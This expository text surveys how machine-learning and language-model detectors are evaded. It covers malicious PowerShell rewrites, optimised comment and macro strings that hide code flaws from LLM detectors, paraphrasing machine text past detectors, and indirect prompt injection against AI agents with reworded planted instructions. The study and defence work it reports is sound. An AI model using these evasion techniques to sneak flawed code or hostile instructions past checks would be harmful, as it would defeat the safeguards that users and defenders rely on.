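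Language models can also serve as detectors. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Ryan Fetterman of the threat research group Cisco Talos tests how well Foundation-Sec recognises malicious PowerShell scripts. Administrators and intruders both use PowerShell, a language for controlling Windows computers. Foundation-Sec is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with extra training on security material, so comparing the two models shows what that training changed.

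The benchmark, from June 2026, implements the definition of an evading input directly. It uses only malicious scripts that the model has classified correctly, and pairs each with a rewritten version that behaves the same. If $s$ is the original and $x$ the rewritten version, then

$$D(s) = 1, \qquad x \sim s, \qquad y(x) = 1.$$

The only open question is whether $D(x) = 0$. If it is, $x$ is an evading input, and the detected equivalent is already known.

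Fetterman checked each rewritten script without running it. One check, usually done with a parser, tested that the script was still valid PowerShell, and others confirmed that web addresses, file paths and the relevant arguments had stayed the same. These checks would expose an accidental deletion, but the stronger reason to accept the pairs as equivalent is that the kinds of change used do not alter what a script does. For example, PowerShell ignores capitalization in command names and treats a built-in short name for a command like the full one.

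The table shows how many rewritten scripts each model missed.

| Kind of rewrite | Scripts | Foundation-Sec missed | Llama missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short names, indirect calls and similar direct changes | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Command or text assembled when the script runs | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Changed capital letters | 63 | 9 | 0 |

Foundation-Sec missed 19 of the 153 scripts, or about 12%. Four of the rewrites evaded detection every time, on four scripts each, while most of the others never did. An attacker who knew which rewrites worked would therefore succeed much more often than 12% of the time. However, four scripts is a very small sample, and a rewrite that works only half the time would still succeed on all four in one case out of sixteen. Fetterman treats the misses as priorities for further testing, not as estimates of how often evasion would succeed in real use.

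Llama may have caught every rewritten script partly because it is more likely than Foundation-Sec to label any script malicious. On 74 pairs of malicious and harmless scripts, Foundation-Sec classified 100% correctly and Llama 95.3%, and Llama's errors were mainly harmless scripts labeled malicious. Comparing the models at the same false-positive rate would be fairer.

Changing the model's instructions did not solve the problem. When Fetterman prompted Foundation-Sec to judge a script's overall purpose instead of individual commands, it caught all four scripts that used a short name for a download command. But on 43 of the scripts with changed capitalization, its misses rose from 5 to 12.

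### Evidence of malice inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, each containing attention heads that bring in information from earlier in the text. Fetterman swapped the heads' internal activity between paired malicious and harmless scripts and found that four heads in layer 12 mattered most to the model's verdict. Intervening on these four removed about 81% of the average margin by which the model favoured "malicious" and changed its answer for 87 of 293 pairs.

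When a rewrite succeeded, these heads still responded to the malicious content, but the feed-forward parts before layer 13 reversed the effect, so evidence that had pushed the model towards "malicious" now pushed it towards "benign". The information had therefore reached the classifier, whereas in the attack that disguised object names in PDFs, it had already been lost during feature extraction.

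Fetterman attributes the reversal to associations that Foundation-Sec learned from its security training. To look for such associations before anyone writes an evading script, he neutralises a command's name inside the model and measures how the verdict changes. For one download command, this made Llama less confident that scripts were malicious but made Foundation-Sec more confident. Foundation-Sec later missed every script that used that command's short name. However, 13 of its 19 misses involved a different command that the test had not flagged, so the method can suggest where to start testing but cannot rule out misses on other commands.

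### Missed under at least one change

Another use of language models is to look for security flaws in source code, often as an automatic check before a company accepts a change to its software. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, a February 2026 study by Sun, Oprea and Wong, tests six models on 5,000 flawed functions written in C or C++. The attacker can make five kinds of change:

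- rename a variable;
- add a comment;
- define an unused macro, a named abbreviation;
- add a block that the compiler skips;
- add a branch that can never run.

Each change contains a string of characters chosen to push a surrogate model, Qwen2.5-Coder (14B), towards answering "benign". The researchers optimised the strings on ten functions, then used them unchanged on all the others. In one test, comments with an optimised string evaded detection for 91.5% of functions, compared with 13.2% for comments with random text.

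Let $S$ be the set of flawed functions that a model detects in their original form, and $F_k$ the functions in $S$ that it misses after change $k$. The study's main measure, the union rate, is the share missed under at least one of the five changes:

$$\frac{|F_1 \cup F_2 \cup \dots \cup F_5|}{|S|} \;\ge\; \max_k \frac{|F_k|}{|S|}.$$

Suppose a model detects ten functions. Adding a comment hides functions 1 to 5 from it, and renaming a variable hides functions 4 to 7. The single rates are 50% and 40%, but the union rate is 70% because renaming also hides functions 6 and 7, which the comment does not. The union rate is never lower than the best single rate, and the two are equal only if the best change works on every function that any other change works on.

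In the table, both "missed" columns are shares of the functions each model originally detected. The last column is a share of all 5,000.

| Model | Detected before | Missed, best single change | Missed, at least one change | Detected under every change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 31.0% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 78.6% | 95.0% | 3.5% |
| StarCoder2 (15B) | 99.0% | 86.8% | 87.7% | 12.2% |
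| Qwen2.5-Coder (32B) | 22.4% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 71.6% | 87.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 28.1% | 44.0% | 41.2% |

Counting every function missed under at least one of the five changes adds almost nothing for StarCoder2, because the macro accounts for nearly all its misses, but it adds about 16 percentage points for GPT-5-mini. If the changes had worked independently, GPT-5-mini would have missed about 66% of the functions at least once. The actual figure is lower because the changes often worked on the same functions.

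The two evasion rates apply to attackers with different opportunities. An attacker who can submit a function only once but knows which change works best on average gets past GPT-4o 71.6% of the time. To reach 87.0%, she has to find out which change works on each function, for example by resubmitting it with different changes until it passes. That is plausible here, because people who submit code usually learn whether it passed the check.

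The union rate also depends on the list of changes. Adding a sixth change could raise the rate but not lower it, so at most the remaining 56% of GPT-5-mini's detected functions are safe from every equivalent rewrite. The newest of these models dates from August 2025, and the results may not hold for later ones. Some of the models were also poor detectors before any changes were made. CodeAstra flagged 70% of harmless functions and GPT-5-mini flagged 54%.

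Sun and colleagues used a parser to check that the changes added no syntax errors, and they compiled 1,434 of the functions. Every function with an added comment, macro, skipped block or dead branch still compiled, as did 90.9% of those with a renamed variable. They did not run the code, because the datasets contain only isolated functions. There is still strong reason to think that adding comments and skipped blocks preserves a function's behavior, because the compiler discards them.

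The union rate is particularly useful for judging defences. After Sun and colleagues retrained Llama on altered code and optimised new strings against the retrained model, four of the five changes worked less often. The skipped block's success rate fell from 99% to 0%, so a defender who tested only that change would have thought the problem was solved. But the success rate for renaming rose from 43% to 90%, and the union rate fell only from 99.9% to 96.1%.

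### Flaws without a malicious author

The study assumes an attacker who wants flawed code to pass the check, but most programmers who write security flaws do so by mistake. A function with an accidental flaw still meets the definition of harmful, because someone else could exploit the flaw. If a variable name or comment happens to hide the flaw from a detector that would otherwise have caught it, the function is an evading input, like malware missed because of the compiler its author chose.

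One of the defences in the study suggests that this is common. Sun and colleagues removed comments and preprocessor lines, which include macros and skipped blocks, before giving the code to the model. This stopped the three attacks that use them and left the other two unaffected. It also raised the number of original, unattacked functions that Llama detected from 1,552 to 1,685, so at least 133 functions it had missed became detectable. Removing a comment cannot remove a flaw, but removing a preprocessor line sometimes changes what the code does. Where the cleaned function is equivalent to the original, the original had evaded detection without any attacker.

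### Malware that asks a model to rewrite it

Some malware now contacts a language model while it runs, but there is little evidence that it can rewrite itself to evade detection. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), from November 2025, describes PROMPTFLUX, a malicious script that requests code from Google's Gemini model to help it avoid antivirus software. One version requests a complete rewrite every hour. Google classed PROMPTFLUX as experimental because its author had disabled a function for updating the script and the malware could not yet compromise a victim's computer. A Russian state group used PROMPTSTEAL in real operations against Ukraine, but that program requests commands for collecting documents and does not rewrite itself. The May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that intruders had used two other programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against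 Ukrainian organisations. Both contain inactive decoy code that a language model probably wrote, but the code was already there when the intruders deployed them. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, from September 2026, describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which chooses its next action by polling four models. The copy that researchers analysed had only placeholder keys for the models, so they never saw it run against a live target. None of these accounts documents malware that rewrote itself during a real attack and got past a detector that had caught the earlier version.

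## Phishing pages and text judged by people

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank, shop or employer so that visitors type in their passwords. It does no harm unless somebody believes it, so the oracle that judges whether an altered page still works has to be a person, whereas a sandbox can record whether an altered PDF still attacks the computer. Judging whether a rewritten text keeps its meaning also takes a human reader, although researchers usually use a similarity score instead.

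### The victim as oracle

Suppose a detector blocks a phishing page and the attacker tries three altered versions. The figures are invented.

| Version | Deceives, of 1,000 visitors | Detector | Passwords stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | alert | 0 |
| Different code, looks the same | 300 | no alert | 300 |
| Logo removed | 50 | no alert | 50 |
| Badly distorted | 0 | no alert | 0 |

The version with different code is an evading input, because visitors see and do the same things as on the original page. The distorted page deceives nobody, so the detector is right to let it through. The page without a logo is harder to classify. It still steals passwords, so it is a false negative, but it deceives only a sixth as many people as the original. If equivalence requires the same effect on the same visitors, the original is not its equivalent. If equivalence only requires both pages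 to imitate the same bank and collect the same passwords, the page without a logo is an evading input.

Two pages can't be treated as equivalent just because they deceive similar numbers of people, since small differences add up. A page that deceives 300 visitors would be equivalent to one that deceives 280, which would be equivalent to one that deceives 260, and so on down to zero. Chains of paraphrases cause the same problem. Whether a page deceives someone also depends on the visitor, much as the effect of overlapping packets depends on the receiving computer.

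### Pages that got past a commercial detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) brought together researchers and practitioners to compare academic attacks with those companies encounter. One of their three case studies examines 100 phishing pages that a commercial detector had trouble classifying, and another analyses the entries to a 2021 anti-phishing competition. They also reviewed recent papers from leading conferences, and concluded that research on attacks needs closer ties to practice.

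The title summarises the researchers' view of how attackers work. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, the researchers could not identify anyone who computes gradients to craft attacks in the real world. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion, reporting no known concrete evidence that a real intruder has used gradient-based attacks.

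Phishers can often evade detectors without using gradients. Some detectors identify the brand a page imitates from its logo, then check whether the page's address belongs to that brand. They can't do this if the page has no logo. An attacker can also make the logo load slowly, so that the detector's screenshot shows it blurred or half-drawn, while a visitor who waits sees it in full. Like the rewordings that evaded the Sigma rules, these changes require some idea of what the detector looks for but no access to a model.

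The evidence about attackers' use of gradients is limited because defenders cannot tell from a finished page how its author chose the changes, and they can study only the pages they discover.

A sample of missed phishing pages does not show how many are evading inputs, because their earlier drafts, which the detector might have caught, are usually unavailable. A defender could restore a missing logo and run the page through the detector again. But unlike an inert marker, the logo helps deceive people, so the restored page may not be equivalent to the missed one.

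### Do the pages still deceive people?

A phishing page that evades a detector may look too odd to fool people. In one study, 126 people viewed phishing pages that had evaded a real commercial detector. According to the University of Liechtenstein's *Award for paper presented at the APWG Symposium on eCrime*, some well-designed pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognised others. The detector's failures therefore matter much more for pages that also deceive people, and the notice suggests that defenders could use the results to set priorities.

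Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, found that participants who said they visited a brand's website more often were worse at spotting phishing. The researchers think overconfidence is the likely cause. The finding is a correlation based on self-reported habits.

These findings show that some of the missed pages are harmful. Showing that a missed page is equivalent to a detected one would also require comparing how similar groups of people respond to the two versions. That experiment would estimate the share of people deceived by each version, but not whether a particular visitor would respond to both in the same way.

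### Changes the visitor cannot see

An attacker can avoid the question by leaving the visible page alone. A browser builds the page from HTML, the code that describes its text, images and forms, and different HTML can produce the same picture. Let $V(x)$ be what the browser displays for page $x$, and $F(x)$ what the page does, such as where it sends a password. Then

$$V(x') = V(x) \ \text{ and } \ F(x') = F(x) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad x' \sim x.$$

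The reverse does not hold, since a page with a slightly different background may deceive exactly the same people.

*Adversarial Challenges and Defenses in ML-driven Cybersecurity Systems*, Montaruli's 2025 doctoral thesis at EURECOM, describes an attack designed to preserve how a phishing page looks and works. The attacker changes the page's HTML, observes the detector's score, and keeps only changes that lower it. Montaruli reports that the attack completely evaded leading machine-learning detectors of phishing pages. He measured their detection rate as the number of queries grew, using a threshold that flags 1% of legitimate pages.

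The thesis dates from December 2025, but the attack had already appeared in *Raze to the Ground* (2023). That paper shows that detectors of the time could be highly accurate in ordinary tests and still fail on altered pages that looked the same to every visitor. It does not measure how later detectors would perform.

These changes to the HTML could not affect a detector that used only a screenshot of the displayed page. The attacker would have to change something visible and risk making visitors suspicious. But a screenshot captures the page at one moment, so if the logo appears later, the visitor sees it and the detector's screenshot lacks it. Similarly, a network monitor and a receiving computer can reconstruct different messages from the same packets.

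### Scores that stand in for meaning

With text, even a small change is visible, and asking people about every candidate sentence in an automated search would take too long. Researchers therefore use a second model to estimate whether two texts mean the same. A common kind, a sentence encoder, converts each text into a vector. If $u$ and $v$ are the vectors of texts $x$ and $x'$, their cosine similarity is

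$$S(x, x') = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The search accepts $x'$ as a rewording of $x$ if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* gives an example in which a similarity score misses a change in meaning. A model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and the second is "Two men are sitting down", which follows. When the second sentence is changed to "Two women are standing down", it contradicts the first, and the model correctly reports a contradiction. But the similarity score between the original and altered versions stays high, so an automated experiment would wrongly count the model's changed answer as a mistake.

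The problem is worse for long texts, because changing one word affects the vector of a long text less than that of a short one, even if the word is "not". Some researchers therefore compare only a window of words around each change.

The 2020 paper tested how easily similarity models make such mistakes by replacing at least three words in each text with their opposites and looking for results that still scored as similar. It tested the Universal Sentence Encoder and BERTScore, which matches the words of the two texts in context and combines their similarities. The encoder was better at separating valid attacks from these false ones in all nine combinations of dataset and target model, and the paper calls BERTScore "nearly ineffectual" for this purpose. Valid attacks were still more than twice as common as false ones at any given threshold.

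### Stricter checks in 2020

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined how much lenient checks inflate the reported success of two leading attacks of the time, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Both attacks replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changes. The classifiers in the study labelled reviews as positive or negative.

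In one case, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". This counted as a successful attack because the classifier's label changed from positive to negative, but a human reader might well have judged the new text negative too.

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They did not ask whether the two texts were "similar", as earlier studies often had, because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ. They proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

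"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" used human ratings to set stricter similarity thresholds, added a grammar checker, and ran TextFooler's search again. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Part of the drop may come from the grammar requirement, which has little to do with meaning and which an attacker who doesn't mind sounding careless could ignore.

The strictness of the checks also affected which attack looked better. TextFooler had reported higher success than GeneticAttack, but it accepted replacement words with a similarity as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack required at least 0.75. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often. The classifiers are now old, but the same problem still affects comparisons of evasion rates from studies with different oracles.

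### Rewriting machine-written text

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) show the effect of the threshold clearly in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*. They used a language model to rewrite machine-written texts so that a detector would label them human. They tested this method on 1,600 texts against the MAGE detector, which missed 0.7% of the original versions.

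When the rewriting model did not have to preserve meaning, 89.5% of the rewritten texts evaded detection. The share fell to 72.5% when the average BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to the original, had to be at least 0.85. Individual texts could still score below 0.85.

The 17-point difference also depends on the detector's threshold. At a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts, MAGE missed 99.5% of the texts rewritten without regard to meaning, 95.7% of those rewritten under the constraint, and 7.8% of the originals.

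In a smaller test on 640 texts, Wang and colleagues varied the required similarity. The middle column gives the detector's average probability that a human wrote the rewritten texts.

| Required average BERTScore | Detector's probability of "human" | BERTScore reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 86.7% | 0.811 |
| 0.85 | 70.7% | 0.858 |
| 0.90 | 1.9% | 0.909 |

The attack almost disappears when the required score rises from 0.85 to 0.90. However, a requirement of 0.90 seems to exclude much ordinary rewording, not just changes in meaning, since paraphrases by a model that was not trying to evade detection averaged only 0.854. The result therefore does not show that a faithful rewrite cannot evade the detector.

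The score is also high for some pairs of sentences whose meanings plainly differ. "Alicia gave Marcus the camera before the concert" scores 0.917 against the same sentence with the names swapped. A sentence saying that a vaccine worked in adults but not in children scores 0.934 against one with the two groups swapped. Both pairs would pass even the strictest requirement in the table. These are short sentences and the paraphrases are whole passages, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but it's hard to see how any single threshold could accept ordinary paraphrases and reject these reversals.

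Wang and colleagues chose BERTScore over Sentence-T5, a sentence encoder, because BERTScore was more sensitive to two people or things exchanging roles. On 15 pairs with such exchanges, BERTScore fell by an average of 6.1%, while Sentence-T5 fell by 0.5%. This does not directly contradict the 2020 finding, which compared BERTScore with a different encoder on different changes. Wang and colleagues describe BERTScore as an incomplete measure of equivalence.

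Another language model rated how well 300 of the texts preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. Texts rewritten without the constraint averaged 4.89, and those rewritten with it averaged 4.94. If these ratings are right, most of the 89.5% may have kept their meaning, and the constraint mainly restricted the wording. But the ratings may be too high, and no human readers checked them.

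One older attack in the comparison replaces letters with lookalike characters, such as a Cyrillic "a" for a Latin one. The altered texts had a BERTScore of only 0.34, but the rating model gave them 4.62. Readers might hardly notice the replacements, so BERTScore can be too strict as well as too lenient compared with human judgment.

### Success against other detectors

Wang and colleagues tested four other detectors on the texts rewritten, with the constraint, to evade MAGE. The two "missed" columns give shares of all the texts. These detectors had already missed some originals, so the last column gives the range in which the evasion rate must lie.

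| Detector | Missed before | Missed after | Possible evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 32% | 58% | 38–85% |
| RADAR | 28% | 36% | 11–50% |
| Binoculars | 47% | 92% | 85–100% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 53% | 91% | 81–100% |

For RADAR, the lowest value is correct if every text it missed before rewriting also got through afterwards. The 8 additional percentage points then come from the 72% it had detected, and 8/72 is about 11%. The highest value is correct if RADAR caught all the texts it had previously missed, so that the whole 36% that got through after rewriting came from texts it had detected before. The true value depends on how many of the previously missed texts RADAR caught after rewriting.

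Whatever the exact values, a 92% miss rate overstates the attack's effect when the detector missed 47% without any attack. The results for MAGE do not have this problem, because it detected almost all the originals.

### When the label is the author

A detector of machine-written text has to decide who wrote the text, not what it means. Morris and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that has to tell modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct answer.

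Equivalence also can't mean sameness of meaning alone when a detector judges authorship. Suppose a person and a language model each review the same scientific paper and make the same criticisms. The reviews have the same meaning, but a detector of machine-written reviews should flag only the model's. Treating them as equivalent would put a positive and a negative input in one class, which the definition of an evading input forbids.

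One can repair the relation by adding the author. Let $m(x)$ be the meaning of text $x$ and $a(x)$ the kind of author, person or machine, that produced this particular copy. Then

$$x \sim x' \quad \text{exactly when} \quad m(x) = m(x') \ \text{ and } \ a(x) = a(x').$$

The rewritten texts in the 2026 study can meet this condition, because a language model produced both versions. If the rewrite kept the original's meaning, a detected original and its undetected rewrite are a proper pair. A machine's draft that a person has rewritten by hand is a less clear case, since people may reasonably disagree about who the author is.

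The repaired relation depends on who wrote the text, which the text alone may not show. A person and a machine can both write "Thank you for your helpful comments". The two identical texts then have different correct labels, so a detector that reads only the text has to get one of them wrong. Longer texts rarely match exactly, and a detector can use statistical traces of the author's style, but a rewriting model can try to remove those traces.

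This also limits how much standard forms can help. If a text detector converted all texts with the same meaning to one standard wording, it would erase the differences in style it relies on, and would have to flag both the human review and the machine's or neither. A narrower conversion can still help, such as turning look-alike characters back into ordinary letters. The classifier in the earlier example, which identifies who wrote source code, used standard versions only for a limited set of changes, which left other signs of the programmer's style in place.

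### Instructions planted in text

The text of an instruction may also not be enough to label it malicious or benign. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email or a bank account. If it reads a web page where an attacker has planted an instruction, it may obey the attacker instead of its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

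In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) point out that whether an instruction is malicious depends on what the user asked for and on the surrounding text. A sentence requesting a payment of $200 may be what the agent needs if the user has asked it to pay a bill, but the same sentence in a hotel review is probably an attack.

Their detector therefore receives the user's request as well as the document. It represents each sentence by two vectors. One encodes the sentence alone. The other is the difference that the sentence makes to the encoding of everything together. If $q$ is the request, $s$ the document, $s_{-j}$ the document without sentence $j$, and $\phi$ the encoder, this second vector is

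$$\phi(q, s) - \phi(q, s_{-j}).$$

A small neural network classifies each sentence from its pair of vectors, and the agent gets the document with the suspicious sentences removed. An authorship detector has no comparable way to get the missing information unless someone keeps a record of who wrote the text.

The victim here is a language model, so researchers can run it to check whether an attack succeeds. The study uses two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the more complex AgentDyn, which record whether the agent does what the attacker wanted. It tests rewordings by having an attacking model revise each planted instruction over six rounds, with feedback after each round on whether the attack worked.

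Rewording the attacks greatly weakened some existing defences. On AgentDojo, a detector called PIGuard stopped every attack in its standard wording, but 26.7% of the attacks succeeded after rewording. Against the new detector, before any training against rewordings, the success rate rose from 0% to 8.0%. Some of these successes are probably evading inputs, since the same attack had failed in its standard wording.

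These percentages are attack success rates, not evasion rates. An attack succeeds only if the detector lets the instruction through and the agent then obeys it. Even with no detector, only 52.5% of the revised attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, so an instruction that the detector missed may still count as a failed attack.

### Training on vectors that may match no sentence

To prepare the detector for rewordings, Liu and colleagues tried two kinds of adversarial training. In one, a language model paraphrased the malicious instructions, and the detector trained on the results. In the other, they left the sentences alone and altered their vectors. If $x$ is the vector of a malicious sentence, the simulated attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that most increases the detector's error,

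$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathcal{L}(g(x + \delta), \text{malicious}) \quad \text{with every } |\delta_i| \le \epsilon_i,$$

where $g$ is the classifier, $\mathcal{L}$ measures its error, and $\epsilon_i$ limits the change to each number in the vector. The method takes a single gradient step as an approximation. No sentence need have the vector $x + \delta$, and if one does, it may mean something else entirely.

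Training on impossible inputs can help by moving the detector's boundary. Suppose the vector has only one number and the detector flags anything above 1.9. A malicious instruction has the value 2.0, and a rewording lowers it to 1.8, so the detector misses it. If the detector trains on values down to 1.75 as malicious, its boundary may move below 1.75, even if no real sentence has exactly that value. The detector would then catch the rewording, but it would also flag a harmless sentence at 1.8.

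As in the Android framework, a detector would be safe from rewordings if it withstood every change to the vector that a real rewording could cause. Withstanding changes within a small box around each vector does not guarantee this, because a thorough rewording may move the vector outside the box. Liu and colleagues propose the method as a hypothesis to test, citing the PDF experiments with conserved features.

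The table gives results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older and relatively weak model. "Attacks" is the share of revised attacks that succeeded, and "tasks" is the share of user tasks that the agent completed when nobody attacked it. The percentages in the left column are the weight of altered examples in training.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks |
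|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 52.5% | 65.8% | 35.1% | 46.7% |
| Detector, ordinary training | 8.0% | 57.6% | 8.6% | 36.7% |
| Altered vectors, 1% | 4.2% | 49.4% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Paraphrases, 1% | 3.8% | 50.5% | 6.5% | 26.1% |
| Altered vectors, 5% | 2.1% | 44.0% | 2.9% | 7.0% |
| Paraphrases, 5% | 0.0% | 41.7% | 1.6% | 3.3% |

Training on altered vectors worked nearly as well as training on real paraphrases, though paraphrases usually preserved slightly more of the agent's usefulness. Liu and colleagues conclude that methods for continuous data, perhaps including those that give provable guarantees, may be useful for text after all. The result is encouraging because neither kind of training used the attacking model's revisions. Still, the attacking model had only six rounds of revision, and an attacker with more attempts might do better.

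On AgentDyn, the detector stopped nearly all attacks at a weight of 5%, but it removed so much of what the agent needed to read that the agent completed only 3–7% of its ordinary tasks.

Even at a weight of 0.1%, training on altered vectors reduced completed tasks there from 36.7% to 27.3%, while successful attacks rose from 8.6% to 10.7%. The figures for ordinary training come from a single trained detector and the others are averages over three, so some of the difference may be chance. On AgentDojo, training on altered vectors at a weight of 0.5% reduced successful attacks from 8.0% to 6.6% without reducing the share of completed tasks.

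The results also varied by task. Adversarial training greatly reduced successful attacks in the banking and messaging tasks with little or no loss of usefulness, but in tasks on the code-sharing site GitHub it made the agent much less useful and only slightly more secure. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the weight separately for each application.

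## How the cases decide that two inputs are equivalent

Whether a missed input counts as evading depends on who or what judges it equivalent to a detected one. The table compares the judges in the six areas of detection. The fourth column covers the changes that attackers could make in the experiments.

| Case | What must stay the same | Who or what judges it | Can the attacker undo the changes? | How the judge errs |
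|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | The state of the receiving computer | Replay against simulated targets, or rules for valid flow records | Delays yes, added packets usually no | Accepts weakened floods and flow records that may carry no working attack |
| PDF malware | The requests the file makes when opened | A sandbox | Often, by inserting and deleting objects | Overlooks behaviour outside the network record, and rejects some working files by chance |
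| Android malware | The results of a set of tests | A start-up test, plus the argument that added code never runs | No, the main attacks only add code | Overlooks a software error that disables only the malicious part |
| Windows malware | What the program does | A list of changes assumed to be safe | Rewritten instructions yes, added imports no | Accepts every file made with a faulty change |
| Commands, scripts and source code | What the command or code does | Running it, or checking it with a parser or compiler | Usually | Accepts valid code that may behave differently |
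| Phishing pages and text | The effect on a visitor, or the meaning | People, or a similarity score | Often | People disagree, and scores accept some reversed meanings |

Some judges examine each altered input, while others approve a kind of change in advance. *URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a general attack toolkit that relies on advance approval. The user lists the permitted changes and any rules the result must obey, and the toolkit searches for a sequence of changes that alters the classifier's output. It enforces the rules automatically but cannot check whether the user chose the right ones.

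Even a simple change to a program can be safe or unsafe depending on the code around it. *AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) gives two versions of a short piece of code that use different registers, the small storage locations inside a processor. Both write the same values to memory but leave different values in the registers. They are equivalent if nothing later in the program reads those registers, but if something does, swapping one version for the other could break the program.

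Karbab's own detector judges similarity with a language model that turns each function of a program into a vector. The detector first uses these vectors to discard ordinary library code, then compares the remaining ones with those of known malware. Karbab warns that if the model places a malware author's encryption routine too close to a library's, the detector may discard the routine before checking whether it is malicious.

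### Why no procedure works for all programs

Suppose a procedure $E$ could take any two programs and correctly decide whether they behave the same. It would also solve another problem. To see how, let $H$ be any program and $w$ any input to it.

1. Write a program A that runs $H$ on $w$ in isolation, without showing any output, and then prints "done".
2. Write a program B that runs forever and prints nothing.
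3. If $H$ eventually stops, A prints "done" and B does not, so they behave differently. If $H$ never stops, neither program prints anything, so they behave the same.
4. The answer that $E$ gives about A and B therefore reveals whether $H$ stops.

Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program stops on that input (the halting problem), so $E$ cannot exist. If A deleted the user's files instead of printing "done", the same argument would show that no procedure can always decide whether a program is harmful.

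*Cure of Computer Viruses* gives a more direct argument for viruses that change as they spread. If a procedure $D$ could decide whether two versions of a virus are equivalent, one could write a virus whose two versions each run $D$ on the pair. They would then behave differently if $D$ returned "equivalent" and the same if it returned "different". $D$ would be wrong in both cases, so no such procedure can exist.

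A review by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists other problems in malware analysis that no general procedure can solve. They include matching a sample against a set of templates and finding behaviour that occurs only after a trigger, such as a particular date.

These proofs assume that programs can use unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle one could follow each program until it stops or returns to an earlier state. But a kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, so this is infeasible.

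The proofs rule out a procedure that is right about every pair of programs, but it is still possible to decide many particular pairs:

- In a restricted language, every program might have to finish and accept only a limited set of inputs. If the input is a single byte, running both programs on all 256 possible values settles the question.
- A proof can use rules that are known to be safe. For example, two neighbouring instructions can change places if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. If a series of such steps turns one program into the other, the two are equivalent. This method is sound, because it never accepts a wrong pair, but incomplete, because some equivalent programs have no such series.
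- Testing can prove that two programs differ, if both finish on the same input with different results. As with the Android apps, agreement on every test in a finite set does not prove that they always behave alike.

An attacker can usually show that two inputs are equivalent more easily than a defender can, because she needs to justify only the change she made, while the defender may have to compare a missed file with thousands of detected ones.

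### Detectors that see through some disguises

A detector can still come with a guarantee for particular kinds of change. Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2007), in *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection*, define such guarantees for obfuscations, which are changes that disguise a program but preserve what it does. Their detector takes a program $P$ and a known piece of malware $M$, and $D(P, M) = 1$ means that it reports $M$, or a disguised version of $M$, inside $P$. Let $O(M)$ be the disguised version and write $O(M) \hookrightarrow P$ if $P$ contains it. For every $M$, the detector is

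$$\text{complete for } O \text{ if } \; O(M) \hookrightarrow P \;\Rightarrow\; D(P, M) = 1,$$

$$\text{sound for } O \text{ if } \; D(P, M) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; O(M) \hookrightarrow P.$$

Completeness means the disguise causes no misses, and soundness means no false alarms. If a detector is complete for an obfuscation $O$, an attacker cannot evade it by applying $O$ to malware it already detects. A detector that flags everything is complete for every obfuscation, so completeness is of little use without soundness.

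Dalla Preda and colleagues apply these definitions to a 2005 detector that searches a program for instructions that match a template of malicious behaviour. The detector allows for renamed variables and for extra code between the matching instructions.

| Disguise | Is the detector complete for it? |
|---|---|
| Rearranging the code in the file, with jumps that keep the order of execution | yes |
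| Adding instructions with no overall effect | yes |
| Renaming variables | yes |
| Replacing instructions with equivalent ones | no |

The last disguise works because the detector still compares individual operations. If an attacker replaces at least one instruction on every path through the malware, no path matches the template. Lucas and colleagues later used such replacements, among other changes, against neural networks.

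An idealised detector could handle these replacements by comparing the effects of instructions instead. Suppose the original program sets a variable to 7 and then to 8. A disguised version subtracts 3 and adds it back before continuing, so the values are 7, 4, 7, 8. Skipping the extra values recovers the original sequence. Dalla Preda and colleagues call a disguise conservative if it always preserves the original sequence of effects in this way. They prove that a detector that looks for this sequence is sound and complete for all conservative disguises, including combinations of them.

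Renaming variables is not conservative, because the names are part of the record. The idealised detector therefore renames the variables in both programs to V1, V2 and so on, in the order they first receive a value, which makes the two records match again.

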